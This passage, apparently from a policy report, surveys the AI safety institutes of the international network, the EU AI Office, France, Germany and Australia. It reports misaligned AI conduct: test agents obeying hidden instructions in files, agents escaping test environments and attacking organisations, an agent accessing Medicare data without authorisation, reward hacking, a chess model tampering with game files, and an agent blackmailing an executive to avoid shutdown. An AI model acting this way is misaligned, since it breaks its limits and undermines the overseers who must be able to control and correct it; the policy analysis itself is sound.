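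Literal translation also produced some odd tests. Canada's institute reviewed the Cantonese answers from the point of view of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt meant to elicit a copyright violation involved T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so a model that helped would not have infringed copyright.

The numbers themselves are only indicative. Members had few reviewers for most languages, and they based the results on a single run per language.

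*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) classes Kenya's role in this exercise as "extractive collaboration", because Kenya annotated the Kiswahili answers but didn't choose the models, define the measures or repeat the evaluation. This is a fair criticism of a network that had made inclusion one of its four priorities. But Kenya also wrote the analysis of the Kiswahili results, and it contributed ten fraud tasks to the next exercise.

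In the cyber strand, Britain tested Mistral Large on Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking tasks, and on a French benchmark of 13,000 prompts. Japan and South Korea supplied translations so that members could check whether the model's hacking skills depended on the language of the instructions. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) gives no scores for this strand. It reports that members spent less time than in the pilot working out why their results differed, because they agreed on their prompts in advance and all used Inspect, the British testing software.

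### The agent exercise

The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested AI agents and was the largest up to then. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain again led on cybersecurity. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) also names Japan as a leader.

Singapore's strand used two models as agents and two others as judges, and the members kept all four anonymous. The agents were given 156 tasks in each of nine languages. These were the languages of the previous exercise, with Hindi added and Cantonese and Malay dropped. Some tasks were plainly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. In others the user's request was innocent, but a file or web page contained hidden instructions to send the user's money or data to someone else. The third group was innocent requests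 that an agent could easily mishandle, such as publishing a batch of posts when one contains a password.

The larger model passed 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one 23%. An agent could fail by behaving unsafely, but also by refusing an innocent task or being unable to use its tools. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, found that such breakdowns were common, occurring in about 30% of the innocent tasks in English. The pass rate therefore does not distinguish dangerous agents from incompetent ones, and an agent could improve its score by learning to use its tools without becoming any safer.

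English had a slight overall advantage, which disappeared in the smaller model. The AI judges were again too lenient in most languages. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that, on average, one judge disagreed with the human reviewers about 23% of the time and the other about 28%. Some judges passed an agent that had begun a malicious task and then paused to ask a question, whereas the human reviewers counted this as partial compliance.

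Some agents also noticed that they were in a simulation. One agreed to invent a person's details and apply for a social security number, and added that such simulations should be used responsibly. At least seven such cases occurred in English across the two models. The testers blamed most on unrealistic tools, but an agent that thinks nothing is real may take risks it would otherwise avoid, or behave better because it suspects a test.

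Several members deliberately changed the method. South Korea varied the "temperature", a setting that controls how random a model's output is, and found no significant effect on the larger agent's safety. It also found that bigger models usually passed more tasks, with one unexplained exception in the fraud tests. France rewrote the judges' instructions. The original asked them to work out whether each task was malicious, which the testers already knew, so France replaced that step with a question about whether the agent's tools had failed.

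In the cyber strand, Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office ran two open-source models on the Cybench and Intercode benchmarks. They started from the same settings, then each varied different ones. A higher temperature made one model less accurate and hardly affected the other, so South Korea's result may not apply to other models. Doubling the text an agent could process per attempt, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, produced almost no extra successes. The testers also found software bugs in 13 to 40% of the tasks the models failed. They thought those tasks were still solvable, but the bugs may have made the models look less capable than they were.

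All the named models in the three exercises were already public, and the testers explained that they cared more about method than results. Using public models made cooperation much easier, because nobody had to share a company's secrets. But it also meant that members did not jointly test an unreleased frontier model in any of these exercises, although the British and American institutes were founded mainly to find dangers before release.

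### What members agreed in Seoul

In February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit, members published a first list of points of agreement and open questions. They met again in Seoul in July, alongside a machine learning conference. They had just completed their first joint guidance, *Best Practice* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), which covers automated evaluation of language models and is mainly for independent organisations that test AI.

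UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes its four parts:

- **Objectives:** testers should define what they want to find out and choose benchmarks that suit it.
- **Comparability:** they should pay attention to the settings they use to run a model and the criteria they use to score it.
- **Elicitation:** they should keep refining their methods until they get the best measure of how the model performs on whatever they want to test.
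- **Running the test:** they should keep proper logs and look for common bugs.

Most of this advice matches the lessons of the joint exercises. The pilot had shown how much settings, scoring and elicitation effort can change a result, and the agent exercise had shown how bugs can hide what a model can do.

Members have agreed on much less about agents, which will be the main subject of their next guidance. Three institutes also published papers on open questions under their own names, so these aren't the network's positions. Singapore's institute discussed how to test a whole AI system as people use it, instead of only the underlying model. France's recommended that testers with limited resources first ask which decision their work will inform, and start with quick tests before going deeper. Canada's argued for as much openness as possible about an evaluation's purpose and method, except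 for material that could help people misuse AI.

The British summary doesn't cover which dangers governments should test for or what results should lead them to act. Two institutes could both follow the guidance while one tested for loss of control and the other for mistakes in customer service. The agreement brings the institutes' testing methods closer together, but not their mandates.

### Did the United States withdraw from joint testing?

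The published records support only part of Rost's argument that the network "has frayed as the United States withdrew from joint testing commitments" and that its coordinating role is now "increasingly nominal".

| Date | Activity | American role on record |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Pilot exercise | Joint leader |
| February 2025 | Multilingual exercise, language strand | Not listed |
| February 2025 | Multilingual exercise, cyber strand | Gave input and analysis |
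| July 2025 | Agent exercise | Not listed |
| July 2025 | Network meeting in Vancouver | Attended |
| December 2025 | Network meeting in San Diego | Host |
| July 2026 | Best-practice guidance | Listed as a member of the network; the guidance builds on a NIST document |

The United States did less joint testing after the pilot, and it was the only one of the ten members that did not take part in the agent exercise. The timing fits the change of administration, and Trump's officials had also cancelled the US AISI staff's trips to the Paris summit.

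The lists of participants aren't completely reliable, though. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) leaves the United States out of the multilingual exercise, although the network's summary says the country helped with the cyber strand. Small contributions can evidently go unrecorded. Japan AISI's *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise* refers to ten participating countries, which would have to include the United States, but that figure may just be the size of the network.

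The claim that the United States "withdrew from commitments" is harder to defend. The 2024 mission statement allowed for joint exercises but did not commit anyone to them, and no public document records a withdrawal. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists the United States among those at the Vancouver meeting, where members published the results of the agent exercise. Kenya helped with the tests but is not on that list. Its absence from the list is weak evidence that it left the network, and so is the American absence from the tests.

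The Americans also took an active part in the network. In February 2026 NIST reported that the consensus emerging from the San Diego meeting reflected many of CAISI's efforts, including its draft guidance on automated benchmarks, and that CAISI would keep advocating American interests in the network. The Americans seem to have moved from running tests with other institutes to shaping the guidance on how everyone should run them. This suited CAISI, whose duties now included ensuring American dominance of international standards.

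In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026) rates the network more highly than Rost does, calling it one of the "most tangible policy innovations" of the summits. Finlay, who runs the non-profit Partnership on AI, wants to link the institutes with the UN's scientific panel on AI so that more countries have a say in what testers measure. This would restore some of the inclusion dropped from the December 2025 announcement, but it might also make members more cautious about what they share.

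### What Britain and the United States could share

Britain and the United States have the most to share, because their institutes have had the best access to the leading developers. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International Network of AISIs?*, proposes asking two questions about any information that would be useful to other members: whether it is sensitive or proprietary, and whether a leak could help someone build more capable AI or threaten national security. Under this proposal, an institute should share the information if both answers are clearly no, withhold it if either is yes, and decide case by case if the answers are uncertain.

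| Recommendation | Kinds of information |
|---|---|
| Share by default | Lessons from building an institute, research agendas, standards for evaluation and risk management, testing software, definitions of an AI incident |
| Decide case by case | Early research findings, test results once a model is public, forecasts of risks and capabilities, detailed test methods |
| Hold back by default | Test results before release, early access to models, model weights and other company secrets, reports of cyber incidents at AI developers |

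Thurnherr sees three benefits in sharing. Common standards would spare developers conflicting demands and give them less reason to move to the most lenient country. Openness would build trust in the two institutes that know the most. Other members could do more useful research if they didn't have to repeat work.

The main risks of sharing are leaks and the loss of companies' trust. Since developers cooperate voluntarily, a company whose secrets spread across ten governments could stop giving its own country's institute access. Leaked test results could point a rival or a criminal towards abilities they hadn't thought to look for. Detailed test methods are also risky to share, because instructions for drawing a dangerous ability out of a model are useful to anyone who wants to misuse it. Thurnherr adds that too much sharing could lead every institute to make the same mistakes, and that some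 duplication is healthy in a young science.

Most of what members have shared publicly, such as Inspect and the best-practice guidance, is material Thurnherr would have them share by default. Canada's institute made a similar distinction in its 2026 paper, which recommended that evaluators withhold jailbreak details and datasets on weapons and cyber-attacks. Britain and the United States shared more with each other when they tested unreleased models together, which Thurnherr's proposal allows between trusted allies.

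The proposal's weak point is how little it offers everyone else. If a new model can break into hospital computers, hospitals in Kenya need protection as much as those in Britain, but Kenya's institute would normally learn about the danger only after the model's release. Sharing a brief warning without the technical details might avoid this delay, and Thurnherr allows for less detailed versions of reports on cyber incidents.

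Thurnherr also saw Britain and the United States in much the same position, but warned that either could lose its advantage. Britain's access depends on companies in another country, and the White House's reported request in September 2026 to keep new models from British testers showed how easily Britain could lose its advantage.

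## The European Union, France and Germany

The EU AI Office can demand information from developers and fine a company that withholds it. The British and American institutes, which belong to the same international network, have to ask developers for access to their models. France and Germany have national institutes without the EU office's powers. France formed its institute by grouping existing state bodies under its national security secretariat. Germany started its institute inside two agencies and has yet to decide what it should become.

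### The AI Office's powers

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the companies that provide general-purpose models, which people can use for many tasks. Under the AI Act, these companies must document their models, explain the models' abilities and limits to businesses that build on them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test those models for weaknesses and misuse, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyber-attacks. Releasing a model under an open licence does not remove these additional duties, as Arab 48 explains.

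The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in Biden's 2023 order, so the European rules cover more models than the American reporting system did.

The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Developers have extra time to comply for models they released before the duties began. The Commission now has four main powers:

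- **Requests for information:** it can require documents and answers from a developer.
- **Evaluations:** if the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can test the model itself. Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces the detailed rules, in force since 10 August, on how developers must provide access and how the Commission chooses independent experts.
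- **Restrictions:** it can limit a model's access to the European market, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.
- **Fines:** a developer can lose up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Britain's institute had no remedy when Anthropic didn't provide Mythos 5.1. The AI Office would have one for a model on the European market, but probably not for a model that a company offers only to American organisations, because the Office's power depends on companies wanting to sell in Europe.

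The AI Office also has a small staff for this work. Before the enforcement powers took effect, Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that only 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, while the British institute has more than 100 technical staff. The Commission has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

In June 2026 the Commission appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 outside experts to help fill the gap by advising on matters such as systemic risks and evaluation methods, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The panel can also act without being asked. A simple majority can send the AI Office an alert about a model, and a third of the members can authorise a proposal that the Commission demand information from a developer. The AI Office may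 refuse such a proposal, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

Much of the AI Office's work, such as checking compliance with copyright rules, has little to do with catastrophic risk. Since 2 December it has also helped national authorities enforce a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

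### Systemic risk and catastrophic risk

The AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk that comes from the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the products and companies that use them. The relevant harms include damage to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole.

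The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drew up and the EU published in July 2025, turns this definition into a list. Its Safety and Security chapter names four risks that developers must always assess:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:** a model could help people carry out attacks or cause accidents.
- **Loss of control:** people could become unable to direct, change or shut down a model reliably.
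- **Cyber offence:** a model could make large, sophisticated cyber-attacks possible, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** a model could help someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

Developers must also look for other systemic risks, such as threats to fundamental rights. The Code is voluntary, and companies can show in other ways that they comply with the Act. The Code's signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral. The first four are American, and by signing they promised a European regulator that they would assess loss of control, a risk the American government left out of its own centre's duties.

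Systemic risk therefore includes most of what people mean by catastrophic risk, but it is broader. A model that spreads discrimination through thousands of companies' hiring systems might count as a systemic risk without threatening mass casualties.

The term is narrower in one respect, because it applies only to general-purpose models. Pralle and colleagues give the example of genome language models, which are trained on genetic sequences and might help someone design a dangerous pathogen. Such a specialised model could cause a catastrophe and still fall outside the Act's category. Pralle and colleagues also point out that the definition concerns risks to the EU market, not to any single member state. This gap is probably small in practice, since a disaster that was catastrophic for Germany or France would almost certainly affect the EU market too.

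Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, has mostly talked about weapons and cyber-attacks. In October she said the current risks were mainly in cybersecurity, and warned that terrorists might later use powerful models or that people might develop biological weapons with them. She was more sceptical of industry warnings about human extinction, which she thought could be part of companies' marketing, according to AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. She added that a company that calls its own system very dangerous shouldn't put it on the market.

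### Enforcement since August 2026

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 24 August | The AI Office sends its first requests for information |
| 9 October | The Scientific Panel holds a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents |
| 14 October | Virkkunen describes the requests in a speech in Dublin |
| 6 November | The AI Office sends OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their agents |
| December | Journalists report plans for formal proceedings against both companies |

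The date of the first requests comes from Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August instead, but Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, so he is more likely to have seen the letters.

Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One covered safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other, about copyright, went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. Arab 48 reports that more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, were answering questions about safety, but if Mondaq is right, that number refers to the copyright requests.

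It is also unclear whether the first letters were legally binding. Mondaq says they were, but according to Mätzler they were titled "Simple request for information". When the AI Office supervises finished AI systems, a company can ignore a "simple" request, though the Commission can fine it for a misleading reply. Mondaq treats requests about general-purpose models as stricter. Virkkunen told journalists that every company replied, as reported in Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, so nobody has had to settle the point.

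The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the agents that broke out of test environments over the summer and attacked other organisations. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which models were involved, which took place in Europe and what the companies had changed afterwards.

Both companies had reported incidents to the AI Office, as the Act requires. But according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen admitted that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and still lacked a full picture. She thought the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. A legal duty to report is of limited use if the developer hasn't noticed the incident, although it gives the regulator grounds to ask why the developer missed it.

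Several articles in October, including Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), called this an investigation, which was premature if they meant formal proceedings. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* quoted a Commission spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected formal proceedings to begin in December or January. The AI Office is not known to have fined anyone or restricted a model under its new powers.

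Any formal case would probably depend on whether the AI Act covers models in testing. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers think this exemption covers the summer's incidents. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official said the rules would not apply during testing but would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market, as had happened with Hugging Face.

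The official's reading makes some sense, since the exemption was presumably meant to protect work inside the laboratory. But it depends on an effect on the EU market, and in November the Commission was still asking which incidents had taken place in Europe. Bloomberg's sources suggest another argument, that the companies may have failed to assess risks properly during internal research. That argument would let the Commission act on poor precautions as well as on successful escapes, but it conflicts more directly with the exemption.

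The dispute matters for catastrophic risk because some of the worst failures could happen before a company puts a model on the market. If the lawyers are right, the AI Office's strongest powers begin only at that point. Stan, however, writes that the Commission can evaluate models before release, and Virkkunen has said that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle.

The AI Office has nonetheless taken loss of control seriously. According to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*, the Scientific Panel's special meeting in October covered the recent incidents, recursive self-improvement and how well people can monitor what models do. The first requests also asked whether companies ran their models in environments they could not escape.

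### France: four existing bodies under one name

France's AI minister, Clara Chappaz, announced INESIA on 31 January 2025, a week before the Paris summit. The full name, *Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle*, translates as the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security. INESIA's mission is to bring together existing bodies, according to Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025); the government did not build a new laboratory.

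LNE (2025) names the four members:

- **ANSSI**, the national cybersecurity agency.
- **Inria**, the national research institute for computer science.
- **LNE**, the national laboratory for measurement and testing, which has carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems, including language, image and robotics systems.
- **PEReN**, a government team of data specialists that helps regulators examine digital platforms.

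This membership largely explains the word "evaluation". LNE had been measuring the performance of AI systems for more than 15 years, long before governments worried about frontier models, and PEReN's job is to examine other people's technology. Chappaz also had a political reason to emphasise evaluation. She said the institute would help people understand AI models and use them with confidence, according to InDiplomacy. The government dossier *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle, 2025) likewise presents INESIA as a way to create trust, alongside plans to spread AI through schools and workplaces.

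"Security" is harder to interpret, because *sécurité* covers much of what English speakers call safety. Road safety is *sécurité routière*, and Canada's AI Safety Institute uses *sécurité* in its French name. But the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which answers to the prime minister and oversees ANSSI, leads INESIA, and LNE lists national security and public trust as INESIA's two purposes. *Sécurité* therefore probably means both safety and security here. France chose the name two weeks before Britain adopted "security", so it wasn't following the British change.

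The dossier calls INESIA a first in Europe, which is wrong if Europe includes Britain. The claim is more accurate if limited to national institutes inside the EU.

INESIA's founding aims are broad enough to cover both a faulty medical chatbot and a model that helps terrorists, so they give little indication of which dangers it puts first. Its published contributions to the international network, such as its work on AI judges and its advice for testers with limited resources, have mostly concerned method, so they don't show how much it does on weapons or loss of control either. Its work for the security secretariat may also stay secret.

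France's INESIA coordinates four existing bodies, so it can use specialists and testing facilities that a new advisory body would take years to acquire. The security secretariat's leadership should also help it handle classified information and reach the prime minister. But this arrangement gives INESIA no new power over developers, and the four bodies also need their staff for other work.

### Germany: an institute still taking shape

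Germany's National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to set up an AI institute. A day later, Bitkom (2026) called it the "AI Security Institute". By the time it opened in August, its official name, AISI Deutschland, stood for both security and safety.

The two words match the government's division of work. dpa-AFX reports that the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) handles security, while the Federal Network Agency handles safety. At first the institute is "virtual", operating through these two agencies instead of as a separate organisation. A digital ministry spokesperson said in early August that the core was already working and had begun talking to the AI Office and to counterparts in France and Britain.

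#### The unsettled scope

The National Security Council's decision seems to have been mainly about what advanced AI means for Germany's cybersecurity, which is understandable given the timing. Bitkom's *Deutsches AI Security Institut auf Weltklasseniveau* (2026) cited the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos in arguing that Germany was poorly prepared and that its government lacked a detailed understanding of frontier models.

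The remit grew when ministers announced the institute on 31 August. The institute will assess the opportunities of AI as well as the risks, advise the government, and pass security findings to businesses and civil society. It will also work with European and American partners towards common standards. The digital ministry plans to give the institute more subjects and capacity in a second phase, but has not said exactly where the limits will be.

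Proposals from outside the government are more specific about catastrophic risk. Pralle and colleagues describe plans for the institute to study chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and loss of control, much as the British institute does. They also want it to examine dangerous specialised models, which the AI Act's rules on systemic risk don't cover. The division between the two agencies doesn't suit such work very well, because an AI agent that broke into a company during a test would be the responsibility of both.

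Pralle and colleagues argue that leaving the scope open also creates a practical problem. A developer deciding whether to share an unreleased model wants to know whether it is dealing with researchers or a future regulator.

The Federal Network Agency's role in enforcing the AI Act makes that worry more concrete. The agency supervises products that previously had no regulator, though bodies such as the financial regulator BaFin still supervise their own sectors, according to Bundesnetzagentur (2026). Developers may fear that the agency could use information they voluntarily shared with the institute to ask the Commission to act against them. Pralle and colleagues therefore suggest that the institute give the two agencies only general findings that don't identify a developer.

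This would encourage companies to cooperate, but it could also prevent an institute that found a serious danger from telling the agency that could act on it. H.R. 9363 creates a similar problem in the United States. An exception for urgent threats might help, but developers would then need to trust the institute not to overuse it.

#### Legal form, pay and location

Digital minister Karsten Wildberger wants "world-class experts", but normal German public-sector pay may not attract them. German rules generally prevent federally funded bodies from paying staff more than comparable federal employees earn, and Bitkom wants an exemption. Most budget proposals range from €60 million to at least €75 million a year, close to the British institute's budget.

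Pralle and colleagues suggest making the institute a limited company (GmbH) owned by the federal government, modelled on SPRIND, Germany's agency for disruptive innovation. A special law lets SPRIND decide when it has compelling reasons to pay more and manage 30% of its annual federal funding flexibly, including by carrying it over into later years. An evaluation team could use the same freedom to change plans when an unexpected model appears.

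The company form would not achieve any of this by itself. As Pralle and colleagues acknowledge, parliament would have to pass similar exemptions, and a public-law body might be able to get them too. The company form also would not make the institute independent of the government, which could appoint the director and issue instructions. The government said in July that it could not yet give details of the long-term legal structure.

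The institute's location was equally contested. Saarland wanted it in Saarbrücken, close to several leading computer science institutes, and offered to help with the rent. Bavaria campaigned for Munich, and members of parliament suggested Dresden and Darmstadt. The government chose Berlin for the first phase so that the institute would be close to ministries, but seems to have left the second phase open. Berlin is the better choice if the institute's main job is advising the government at short notice, sometimes with classified material. Choosing another city would serve the reasonable aim of spreading federal bodies around the country, but would do little to improve the advice.

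#### Developments since the opening

After American AI companies called for slower development in September, Germany's digital ministry said the new institute would identify security risks early, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Bundesregierung* (2026). But Franziska Weindauer, who runs the AI laboratory of the TÜV, Germany's best-known family of inspection companies, said the same month that it was still unclear how the institute would be organised. She also wanted language models to undergo compulsory inspection before release, according to dts Nachrichtenagentur's *TÜV will Pflichtprüfung für KI-Sprachmodelle* (2026). Inspection companies have a commercial interest in such a rule, but she could still be right.

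In October, BSI president Claudia Plattner called for rules that go beyond companies' voluntary promises and for a body to check compliance. Presse Augsburg's *BSI kritisiert KI-Anbieter für laxen Umgang mit IT-Sicherheit* reports that she wanted the rules to establish who owns an AI agent, who gave it a task and what it may do. The institute is not a regulator, so another body would presumably check compliance.

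Later that month the government told parliament it would expand the institute. It also plans to spend up to €250 million on secure AI services for public authorities, according to mobiFlip's *Bundesregierung*, but that money is not for the institute. The government said the BSI had been discussing Mythos with Anthropic but had not tested the model itself.

### Do the national institutes duplicate the AI Office?

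German and EU work already overlaps somewhat. The BSI examined the attack on Hugging Face, and the AI Office questioned OpenAI about the same incident. If Germany adopts the broader proposals, its institute will also study three of the four risks in the Code. Developers could reasonably complain about answering similar questions from EU, German and French bodies.

The AI Office needs to know whether a company obeyed European law, while a national government needs to know whether its hospitals and power stations are in danger. National security remains each member state's responsibility. A German institute could examine a specialised biological model or advise ministers on a secret threat, neither of which fits easily into the AI Office's work on general-purpose models.

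National institutes could also help the AI Office by developing tests and supplying expertise, especially while it has so few people working on safety. LNE's long experience of measurement would be useful to any regulator that wants its results to survive a legal challenge. In turn, national authorities that enforce the AI Act can ask the Scientific Panel for support through the AI Office, according to EUR-Lex.

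The AI Office and national institutes can share test methods and general warnings more easily than evidence about a particular company. If the AI Office obtains a company's secrets by legal order, it can't simply pass them to every national institute. A German institute that promised developers to keep their information from regulators couldn't help the AI Office in the cases where help would matter most.

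For Germany, a shortage of testing is a bigger problem than duplication. Pralle and colleagues expect the country to depend on what foreign institutes are willing to share until its own is fully built. In *Errichtung eines KI-Sicherheitsinstituts* (2026), OpenAI registers as a supporter of a German institute and offers its experience from abroad. Its support would be worth more if it included access to unreleased models.

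## Australia, Canada, India, Japan, Singapore and South Korea

Australia, Canada, India, Japan, Singapore and South Korea all put "safety" in their institutes' names. Five did so before Britain dropped the word in February 2025, and Australia did so nine months after. None of the six institutes can force a developer to hand over a model, but they do quite different jobs.

| Country | Start | Host | Legal basis | Public money |
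|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Announced November 2025, operating since June 2026 | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Government decision | A$29.8 million over four years |
| Canada | November 2024 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | Government decision | About A$50 million over five years |
| India | Announced January 2025 | IndiaAI Mission, a programme of the electronics and IT ministry | Government decision | About ₹20 crore (some US$2.5 million) for the mission's whole safety programme |
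| Japan | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Government decision | Unclear in 2024 |
| Singapore | May 2024 | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | Designation of an existing centre | About A$11 million a year |
| South Korea | November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | The act allows state funding but sets no amount |

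Australia's AI Safety Institute still has its original name and parent department, according to its *About us* page. The figures for Singapore and Canada come from Weatherall (2026), *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI*. In July, Weatherall still called both bodies AI Safety Institutes.

### How Australia got its institute

Australia promised an institute at the Seoul summit in May 2024 and took 18 months to announce one. The industry minister, Ayres, told reporters on 25 November 2025 that he expected it to be running early in 2026 (*Doorstop on funding an AI Safety Institute*). The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2025), a set of internal papers released under freedom of information law, gave 30 April as the date for in-house testing of frontier models. The institute opened on 2 June, according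 to Digital Watch's *Australia launches AI Safety Institute to boost trust in AI adoption*.

A few months' delay for recruitment and computer systems is normal for a government department. But Ed Husic, a former technology minister from the governing Labor party, complained that the government had let a whole year go by, according to Dudley-Nicholson and Garbutt-Young in *'Deceiving' AI tech to be expanded in Australia*. They also report that the government had moved from planning mandatory guardrails to updating existing laws.

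The institute was designed for that second approach. The safety chapter of the December 2025 National AI Plan, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, leaves existing regulators responsible for AI in their own fields and has the institute give them technical advice. There was talk of a watchdog at the announcement because the institute was to help other regulators make AI companies obey the law, but it had no enforcement role of its own.

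### A small branch with three goals

The three goals of Australia’s AI Safety Institute are to:

- test new models and applications and study what they can do;
- help regulators and other public bodies deal with new dangers as they appear;
- influence the way companies build and use AI, and the international rules for it, so that the results are safe and serve Australia.

Australia's assistant technology minister, Andrew Charlton, has emphasised testing most. In his July 2026 speech, *AI Safety Forum*, he said "we are not building a think tank" but "a national testing capability". The department's February plan focused less on testing. Its first objective was to help the government understand developments in AI, with technical evaluation as one way of doing so.

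The planned structure supports the same conclusion. The institute is a branch of the department's technology policy division, with four teams. The first evaluates advanced systems and does safety research. The second looks for emerging risks. The third advises agencies and deals with outside experts and the intelligence services. The fourth manages relations with regulators and tracks whether they act on the risks identified. Unless the evaluation team is much larger than the others, most of the staff will do work closer to a think tank's.

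Under the February plan, the institute has no statutory powers, is "not a compliance or enforcement body" and doesn't advise the public. A separate body, the National AI Centre, turns the institute's findings into guidance for businesses.

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources received A$29.8 million over four years from 2025–26 to set up the institute, and will get A$7.9 million a year from 2029–30 to run it. (Weatherall gives A$29.4 million for the first four years, but the department's own figure is probably more reliable.) The four-year sum averages about A$7.5 million a year, but the institute may have somewhat more to spend in each of the last three financial years because it opened only in the final month of the first.

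Weatherall puts the annual budget of Canada's institute at about A$10 million and Singapore's at about A$11 million. Australia's has the least money of the three, but its minister wants a national capability for testing the most powerful models. Weatherall reports strong support at the July forum for a much bigger budget. The Straits Times reported further calls for more money and staff after an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal (*OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*).

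### From scams to misalignment

The National AI Plan divides the institute's subject into "upstream" risks and "downstream" harms. Upstream risks come from what a model can do and how developers build and train it. Downstream harms are those people suffer when someone uses the system. For example, a model's ability to imitate voices would be an upstream risk, and a pensioner losing her savings to a cloned voice would be a downstream harm.

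Most of the plan's examples are of downstream harms, including apps that make fake nude images, child abuse material, fraud, biased algorithms and the misuse of First Nations cultural property. The plan leaves "the most serious risks" to the Department of Home Affairs, the intelligence agencies and the police. Home Affairs coordinates a group on AI and synthetic biology, and national security agencies work with foreign partners on the prospect of artificial general intelligence. A reader of the plan in December 2025 could reasonably have expected the institute to monitor frontier models but spend much of its time on everyday harms.

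By July, Charlton was describing something more ambitious. He called the defining question of AI safety whether "humans remain in control of what AI does". He still included a "near term" of children's apps, medical devices, workplace surveillance and automated welfare decisions, but he spent most of the speech on frontier risks. He named four:

- autonomous systems that act with less human oversight at each step;
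- dangerous biological knowledge reaching non-state actors;
- chatbots that can influence what millions of people believe at once;
- misalignment, meaning systems that pursue goals different from the ones people intended.

He put misalignment "above all" the others and illustrated it with three experiments. In 2016 OpenAI researchers trained an AI to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it with points for hitting targets along the course. The AI therefore drove in circles around a lagoon, crashing and catching fire, and beat every human score without finishing the race. In the second experiment, researchers asked leading models to beat a strong chess engine. One that was losing reasoned that its task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly", and hacked the files that stored the pieces' positions.

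The third was a test by Anthropic in which an AI agent managed a fictional company's email. The agent learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon. It tried to blackmail him in 96% of trials.

Charlton describes all three systems as "doing what we said, rather than what we meant". This fits the boat, whose designers rewarded the wrong thing, and mostly fits the chess player. It fits the blackmail poorly, because in Charlton's account nobody had told the agent to protect itself. The blackmail is therefore the case most relevant to loss of control, but it is also the most artificial. Charlton acknowledged that the researchers had engineered the situation and that nobody had observed such behaviour in the real world.

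Charlton wanted Australia to deal with these problems while they were "still confined to the testing lab", but one kind of misbehaviour had already occurred outside it. On 18 June an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to unpublished statistics held by Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August and told the government on 10 September, so Charlton could not have known. The breach exposed no sensitive personal data, and The Straits Times describes it as not malicious. But the new institute, set up to spot emerging risks, did not learn of this incident on a government system until OpenAI reported it. The institute's page mentions memorandums of understanding with frontier AI laboratories but doesn't name the laboratories, so it is unclear whether OpenAI had signed one.

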